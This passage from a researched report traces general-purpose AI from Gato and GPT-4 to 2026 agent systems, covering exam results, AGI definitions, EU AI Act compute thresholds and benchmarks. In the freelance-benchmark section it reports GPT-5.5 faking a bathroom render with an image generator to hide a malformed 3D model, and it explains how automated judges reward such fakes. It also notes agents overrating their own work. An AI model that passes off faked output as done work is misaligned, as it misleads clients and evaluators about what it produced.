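In *Boxing*, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any that had trained on other tasks, perhaps because the game looks unlike the rest of the data. The other three results show some transfer, mostly from similar tasks. The results were more encouraging in a robot experiment, where Gato's training data had only shown the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. The gap is too large to dismiss, though the new task was close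 to the original one, and the researchers had also found that adding simulated demonstrations of the new task helped.

All of these tests involved changing Gato's weights. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to hold enough of a game or robot demonstration to learn from. It could do many more kinds of task than GPT-3, but it did not pick up new ones from examples in its input, as GPT-3 appeared to. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor of about the same size with the same limitation. This robot controller covered 253 tasks and could generate extra practice data, but people first had to steer a robot through each new real-world task between 100 and 1,000 times.

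## 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 and the first scale of generality

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Like GPT-3, it could attempt almost any task described in words, but it did many of them much better and also accepted images. It scored well on so many exams written for people that some researchers thought AGI had begun to arrive. Others pointed to simple tasks it still got wrong. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems on both performance and generality. The European Union also had to decide which models counted as general, because its AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide them.

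### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's results on more than 30 exams and contests. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for any of them. Some questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The table gives percentiles among human test-takers for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

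| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for American lawyers | 10th | 90th |
| GRE verbal, for graduate school applicants | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 80th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |
| American biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| Advanced Placement English literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest | 4th–8th | 45th–66th |
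| AMC 10, the version for younger pupils | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | Below 5th | Below 5th |

GPT-4's results were broad but very uneven. It did far better on the AMC 12 than on the easier AMC 10, where it scored 30 out of 150, less than the 37.5 points the contest gives for leaving every question blank.

GPT-4 also beat the best results from other models on six of seven standard benchmarks, including results from models tuned for a particular benchmark. The comparison is less clean for one of the six, a set of school mathematics problems, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training. When OpenAI translated MMLU into 26 languages, GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of them than any earlier model had scored in English.

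Most of the exam ability seems to have come from pretraining. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 on human judgements of its answers, but the model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this stage.

### How good the bar exam result was

The bar exam result attracted the most attention, but *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* found that GPT-4's reported ranking in the 90th percentile was probably too high. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and the figure seems to match an unofficial chart for exams held in February. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, so the same score ranks higher among them than it would among July candidates.

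GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. First-time test takers average about 288, which would put GPT-4 at roughly the 62nd percentile. Among people who passed, its percentile falls to between the 45th and 48th overall, and to about the 15th on the essays. These figures rest on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. The paper also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded.

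Even so, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, which scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers by the same method. The implications for legal work are less clear, because a person who passes the exam can usually do many related things it doesn't test, and nobody could assume the same of a language model.

### Image input

GPT-4 could take text and images in any order but produced only text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what is funny about a picture of a smartphone with a large, old-fashioned monitor plug in its charging port. GPT-4 describes the picture and explains that the joke is the mismatch between the plug and the phone.

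Adding image input had mixed effects on GPT-4's exam scores. The model rose from the 62nd to the 80th percentile on the quantitative GRE, but did slightly worse on the AMC 10 and a chemistry olympiad. Image input still made the model more general, because the same weights could now process charts, photographs and screenshots.

### The "Sparks" study

Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had access to GPT-4 before its release. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, describes their experiments with an early text-only version. They worried that GPT-4's training data might include the standard benchmarks, so they made up unusual tasks and asked follow-up questions, as a psychologist might in an interview.

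Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4, for example, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also had it write code to draw a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. The drawing was crude but recognisable. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI, because it handled mathematics, programming, medicine, law and much else, often at close to human level.

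Bubeck and colleagues also recorded many failures. GPT-4 got only 58% right when asked to evaluate expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with single-digit numbers, but did much better when asked to write out the steps. It struggled to write a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, which requires planning the ending before starting. They thought such mistakes came partly from the model producing text one token at a time, with no chance to revise. They also noted that it invented facts and did not learn from experience.

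Critics objected mainly that other researchers couldn't check the work. The early version was not publicly available, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the details of its training data, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a supposedly new task resembled something in that data. Many of the results were also single conversations chosen by the researchers, which can show that GPT-4 is able to do a task but not how often it succeeds. Bubeck and colleagues called their own approach somewhat subjective and informal.

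The criticism is fair, and it weakens the claim about AGI more than the claim about breadth. A few examples are enough to show that one model can write a proof, a program and a poem, but showing that it writes them as well as people do requires a careful sample.

### An experiment with 758 consultants

In 2023 there was almost no rigorous field evidence of how generative AI affected professional work, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to how to write prompts.

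Some consultants worked on 18 small tasks involved in developing and launching a new product. Others had to solve a business problem by combining figures in a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Both are ordinary consulting work, but the researchers had designed the business problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, gives these results:

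| Task | Without AI | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a product | Baseline | 12.2% more tasks completed, 25.1% faster, 40% higher quality |
| Business problem | 84.5% correct | 60.0% and 70.6% correct in the two GPT-4 groups |

The average loss on the business problem was about 19 percentage points. GPT-4 made the consultants much better at one kind of task and much worse at another that looked about as difficult. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between such tasks a "jagged technological frontier", and researchers now use "jaggedness" for uneven ability in general. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured jaggedness by comparing AI systems' abilities with people's.

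The experiment measured people working with GPT-4, so the losses depend on both how bad its advice was and how readily the consultants accepted it. The experiment also used a problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the 19-point loss doesn't show how often consultants would meet such problems. Still, professionals with good reason to get the answer right often failed to notice that GPT-4's advice was wrong. Users can't safely assume that a system that does well on one task will do well on another that looks similar.

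### The argument that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, the magazine *Noema* published the essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI was already here. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that the leading language models were general in five ways:

- They could discuss any topic that people had written about online.
- They could perform many kinds of task, such as summarising, answering customers' questions and transcribing speech.
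- Some could handle images, sound or video as well as text.
- They worked in dozens of languages.
- They could attempt a new task from an instruction or a few examples.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasized the ability to take instructions. They considered a system narrow if it could only do tasks its engineers had chosen in advance, no matter how many. By this standard, the 2017 MultiModel was narrow even though it could do eight tasks, while a model that can follow a description of a new task is general.

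"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compared that year's models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than a modern computer, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed for many different jobs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly expected people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals as flawed but genuine examples of AGI. They thought that fixing every flaw would take superintelligence, which is a separate project.

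Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied within weeks in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They argued that the essay lowered the standard for AGI. People who had helped popularise the term expected AGI to be about as reliable as human intelligence. The models of 2023 could not dependably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up, although their training data presumably explained how to do all three.

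This is a good reply to the essay's boldest claim, that the models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that has a measurable result. It also shows a weakness in the comparison with ENIAC, because a slow computer still gets the right answer if you wait, while waiting doesn't correct a language model's wrong answer.

Marcus and Davis also argued that being useful for many purposes doesn't make something intelligent. Graphics chips, for instance, are useful for training neural networks as well as for video games, and nobody calls them AGI. This comparison is less convincing, because a graphics chip needs a new program for each new job, whereas a language model can start a new job as soon as someone describes it.

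The two sides mostly disagreed about how well a system has to perform to count as AGI. The models of 2023 were clearly general-purpose but too unreliable to match people on most cognitive tasks. The argument resurfaced in 2026 in a *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes.

### The Levels of AGI scale

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) agreed that generality is essential to AGI but argued that a definition also needs a standard of performance. Their scale has six levels of performance and two columns, for narrow and general systems. The table shows where they placed some well-known examples. "Skilled adults" means people with the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare a system only with people fluent in it.

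| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
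| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

(AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions.)

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better or worse on the rest. Physical tasks don't count towards the level, but the ability to learn new skills and knowing when to ask for help do. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1 overall.

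The scale makes the argument over Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay easier to follow. The essay described what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI, while most older definitions are closer to Competent AGI.

The scale is much harder to use for measurement, because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass to reach a level. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%. Suppose a system performs at Expert level on 60 tasks out of 100 and at Emerging level on the other 40. If it must pass more than half the tasks, it is an Expert AGI. If it must pass 90%, it is an Emerging AGI, two levels lower.

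The level also depends on which people count as skilled. GPT-4's bar exam score would rate as Expert by OpenAI's percentile, Competent compared with first-time takers, and just short of Competent compared with people who passed. Morris and colleagues acknowledged most of these gaps. They called their ratings approximate and said that firm ones would need a standard set of tasks that testers could keep adding to.

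### Grading generality

Morris and colleagues divide performance into six levels but generality into only two, narrow and general. Yet they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which sounds like a matter of degree. The agent that learned all 57 Atari games with one set of weights was broader than Deep Blue and far narrower than ChatGPT, but on their scale it has to go in the same category as one of them.

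Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argued that generality comes in degrees, and that regulators need to know how general a system is to predict its effects. They proposed six grades:

- **G.0:** The system can't perform a task in any domain.
- **G.1:** It masters one task, such as a single game. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, here.
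- **G.2:** It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** It succeeds in several domains that call for different abilities. They put ChatGPT-3.5 here because it could look up information, give advice and translate.
- **G.4:** It succeeds in most domains of human cognitive work.
- **G.5:** It can do every cognitive task that people can.

This places the Atari agent more sensibly, at or near G.2. AlphaZero would have to stay at G.1 because each trained copy could play only one game.

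The grades are uneven, however. G.3 covers everything from a system that works in two domains to one that falls just short of a majority, so a system could easily become much broader without changing grade. The grades also still depend on performance, through words such as "mastery" and "successfully", which are not defined by percentiles. A lenient judge could give G.4 to a system that attempts every kind of task but does most of them badly, while a strict judge could give it G.1. The number of domains, like the number of tasks, also depends on how someone divides them up.

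### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. They must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or development before they go on sale. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with a model trained only to spot faulty parts on a production line.

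The definition leaves companies to guess how many tasks make a "wide range". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a full list of tasks isn't feasible and use a simpler test instead. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

1. Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication.
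2. It can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10²³ floating-point operations because developers use roughly that many to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. It singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The test is only a guide, since a model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and some models that fail it may still qualify.

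### Whether the test tracks breadth

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, and its own examples show why. It lists nine models that are not general-purpose, but the test correctly excludes only three. The other six, including models that transcribe speech, sharpen images and generate music, are narrow but pass because they used 10²⁴ FLOP in training and produce a suitable kind of output. The Commission presumably picked some of these examples to illustrate exceptions, so they don't show how often the test would fail in practice.

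Older models offer another check. A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³. The table applies the test to GPT-3, two other models from before the Act, and two of the Commission's examples.

| Model | Approximate FLOP | Suitable output? | Passes the test? | What it can do |
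|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Many tasks described in text |
| T0 | 7 × 10²² | Yes | No | Many tasks described in text |
| Gato | 4 × 10²¹ | Yes | No | Text, images, games and a robot arm |
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | One task |
| Chess program | 10²⁴ | No | No | One task |

Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not how varied its training was. The chess program and the speech transcriber both used more than GPT-3. The test excludes the chess program only because it doesn't produce language or images, so the separation of broad models from narrow ones depends heavily on that condition. Whether Gato should have passed is more debatable than it seems, because the Act requires competence as well as range, and Gato did many of its tasks poorly.

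The threshold also has to be somewhat arbitrary. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the European Commission's draft had set it at 10²², which T0 would have exceeded. The Commission raised it because the examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups. That reason concerns who should have legal duties rather than what the models can do. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build equally broad models with less compute, and these would fall below a fixed threshold.

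The test still has a large practical advantage for a regulator, because a company can estimate its training compute without first agreeing on a list of tasks. The Commission says it may also use benchmarks in future, which would require it to choose the tasks.

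## 2025 and 2026: what one system can do, and where it falls short

In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose systems went from answering questions to carrying out long pieces of work, mainly because of two additions. Developers used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they put the models in a harness with tools such as a web browser, a place to run code, and control of a screen and keyboard. By November 2026, the same model could direct the writing of a small operating system and steer a simulated robot. But in mid-2026 the best model tested produced acceptable work on fewer than one in six freelance projects, and the general models that played chess in 2025 were weaker than many amateurs.

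### Rewarding right answers

Narrow systems had already learned to play Atari games and chess through reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied it to written reasoning in its o1 model, released in September 2024, but published few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its method openly when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

DeepSeek started from a pretrained language model and gave it mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, setting out its working before the final answer. A simple program rewarded an attempt if the answer was right. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The training software then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

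advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and the one right attempt gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

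In its first experiment, DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning. During training, the model still began to write longer reasoning, check its steps and drop approaches that weren't working. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Later in 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University questioned how much of this ability was new. They found that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions with reasoning training. This suggests that the training mostly made good solutions more likely to come first, which is still very valuable to a user who wants one right answer. The later results in research mathematics are harder to explain this way. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, Astra helped prove that infinitely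 many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240.

### Why mathematics and programming gained most

A computer can check a sum or run a program's tests millions of times at almost no cost, but it has no comparable way to check a marketing plan. Either an expert has to read every attempt, which is slow and expensive, or a second model has to grade them, in which case the model in training may learn to write plans that score well without being good.

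In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reports that human evaluators accepted 6.25% of the freelance projects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed, while an automated judge accepted 17.9%. One project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering one from the 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the problem, but an automated judge that can't operate the software reliably would miss it. An AI model trained on such a judge's grades would be rewarded for this kind of fake.

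GPT-6 Astra's scores fit this account. It solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. It scored 8.6% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi's review of a rival model. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one test may have a harsher pass mark. Further training can also improve performance on legal work. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had trained to follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a pass rate on another legal test more than double that of Anthropic's best public model.

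### How a model uses tools

A language model only produces tokens, so the harness has to turn some of them into actions. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to run code, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates its next step, and the cycle continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can avoid them by writing one line of code for the harness to run.

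The same cycle lets a model operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic released an experimental version of this ability for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and it made many errors. Digital Trends' *Anthropic's Claude can now control computers like people do* explains that the model looked at a screenshot, counted how many pixels it had to move the cursor, and clicked. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot in screenshots of professional software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. This skill greatly widens what a model can do, because most software is designed for people with a mouse and keyboard, and a model that can use both doesn't need a special connection to each program.

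Long tasks also need memory, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Earlier harnesses compressed previous work into a summary, which could leave out why a fix had failed. OpenAI's coding harness now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work.

A harness can also run many copies of a model at once. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage and a login screen. Another team of 1,000 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Both demonstrations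 are Anthropic's own, and the tasks suit large teams of agents unusually well because automatic checks can catch many mistakes without anyone reading the work.

### One system or several

All 1,000 agents in the Fermat experiment ran on Fable 5.2, so it is fair to count them as one system. Some products use more than one model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes a model that can direct subagents running on Hydrogen, a faster model in the same family. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Users see a single assistant in both cases.

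The harness can matter as much as the model. On SWE-sweep, a software test, Neon scored 12.8% in a minimal harness and 39.0% in Google's own, with the same weights. But better weights can make part of a harness unnecessary. Earlier Claude models needed extra tools and data, such as maps, to play *Pokémon FireRed*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 played through the game in June 2026 from screenshots alone.

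Tools also differ in how much of the skill they supply. A browser gives a model access to information, but the model still has to judge what it finds. An image generator supplies a skill that the model may lack, as the bathroom project showed. For a user, the whole product is one system, but someone who wants to know what a single model has learned should count only what that model's weights do, and should name the harness it ran in.

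Announcements that involve several models can make it even harder to tell what one system can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow came from an unreleased model, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The result is therefore poor evidence of what Astra could have discovered.

### The leading systems in November 2026

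By late 2026 the main developers sold families of models. OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Anthropic's most capable model open to everyone was Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, though the company still recommended the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most tasks. Google had Gemini 4 Carbon for long, difficult projects, Hydrogen for quick jobs and Neon in between. Turnover was rapid, with Neon replacing Argon, which was about seven weeks old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

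The table gives a recent result for each of several functions. Some of the figures come from press coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Most of the scores originally come from the developers.

| Function | System | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
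| Recalling facts without inventing any | Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026 | 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, the best score at the time | Tom's Hardware |
| Reading professional charts | Claude Fable 5.2, November | 73% without tools, 92% with them | thezvi |
| Reading printed string quartets | GPT-6 Astra, September | 0.84 out of 1 (GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.19) | OpenAI |
| Handling sound and video | Gemini 4 Neon, November | Accepts both, with documents, in inputs of up to 1 million tokens | Google |
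| Finding obscure facts on the web | GPT-6 Astra, September | 91.5% on BrowseComp | OpenAI |
| Software engineering | Claude Fable 5.2, November | 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 (Fable 5.1: 56.3%) | Hindustan Times |
| Scientific work on a computer | Claude Mythos 5.2, November | 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Hindustan Times |

(Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra has since set a new high on the science test.)

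The models accept more kinds of data than they produce. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5, for example, as accepting text and images but producing only text. But text includes code, so a model that can't output images can still write instructions for a drawing program. In the freelance tests, several text models produced animations and 3D jewellery this way.

None of these models was best at everything. Fable 5.2 did surprisingly badly on Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending business, where Neon earned the top score of $16,843. Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, found that Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for its stock, took few financial risks and suspected that customer complaints and failing suppliers were tests. It was in fact being tested, so the result may understate how well it would run a real business.

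### Tests of professional work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do the kind of work people are paid for. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A model receives the request and any reference files, then produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on just under half of the tasks. Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9%.

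GDPval is easier than office work in one respect, because each request contains everything the model needs. In an office, much of the work is finding out what the client wants. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of longer workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check this result, and the gain can't be added to scores on the original GDPval.

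Scores on the Remote Labor Index are much lower. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the system's work passes only if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

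| System | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch, late 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 made another large gain in November.

Part of the rise came from the harness. The Center for AI Safety gave its three newest entrants, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which helped because the first agent tended to overrate its own work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because its prices were higher, and the other two had $50. The index therefore measures how well a good setup performs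 at a given time, and the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates the improvement in the models alone.

The results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are compatible despite the gap between their scores. A model may write a memo as well as a consultant but be unable to deliver a dimensioned floor plan with matching 3D renders, a job that fails if one file is bad. In three sample projects, Fable 5's ring, advertisement and floor plan were clearly better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety judged that none would be accepted as finished work.

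### Full and partial completion

Some tests give credit for part of a task. An agent that correctly updates nine of the ten customer records it was given may earn 90% on a partial score and zero on a strict one. OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, has both kinds of score, and so does Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with results that a computer can verify. The figures for Agents' Last Exam come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 public tasks.

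| Test | System | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% | 89% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

OpenAI's launch page gives only the partial score for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. That score and Fable 5.2's come from different versions of the test, so comparing them doesn't show which model uses a computer better. On the same version, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

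The gap between the two columns reflects partial credit on tasks the models didn't complete. If every completed task earned full credit on OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 must have averaged about 76% credit on the rest. Whether a mostly finished task is useful depends on the job. A mostly finished presentation saves time, but if one customer record is wrong, someone has to find it.

Small differences in rank mean little here. Carbon completed four more tasks than Astra, and each model ran in a different harness. Opus 5.5 also completed more tasks than Astra but scored lower on partial credit, so their order depends on which measure is used.

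### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares models by how long a task they can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, not by how long the model runs.

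In March 2025 METR found a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered its tasks too short to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably.

Those tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields in July 2025, it found horizons of about one to several hours in programming, mathematics and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in programming might have had a horizon of only one to three minutes on these on-screen tasks. Horizons were growing at similar rates across these fields. Computer use has improved a great deal since then, so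 the 2025 gap is not a guide to the current one.

A time horizon doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. Task length is a reasonable measure of difficulty within programming, but not across different kinds of work.

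Horizons also depend on the set of tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its test. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, although with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection came from METR's programme. He doesn't blame METR for this, but results from the same set of tasks aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

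### Games and robots

Agent57 needed the equivalent of decades of practice at each Atari game. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow spoken or written instructions across different 3D video games. It works from the screen image and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The original SIMA had completed 31% of a set of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and DeepMind said that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. SIMA 2 also did better than the original in two games it had not been trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*. It still had trouble with tasks that took many steps, partly because it remembered only its recent actions.

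Developers build general robot models by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further on recordings of people steering robots. The resulting model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces arm movements. Gato worked similarly, but the newer models are trained on far more text, images and robot recordings.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested one of these models, Physical Intelligence's π0, in their own laboratory. The laboratory and many of the objects were new to the model. In more than 300 trials, with no additional training, it succeeded on simple tasks roughly 20% to 50% of the time, which is impressive in an unfamiliar room but far too unreliable for a household appliance. A successor, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Physical Intelligence found that after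 training in about 100 different places, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Varied training data seems to help a great deal, though tidying a room is a small part of housework.

Models without specialised robot training have also begun to control robots. In the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI system uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 also beat most of the systems built specifically for robots and could do some robot tasks it was not explicitly trained to do. The company showed it controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

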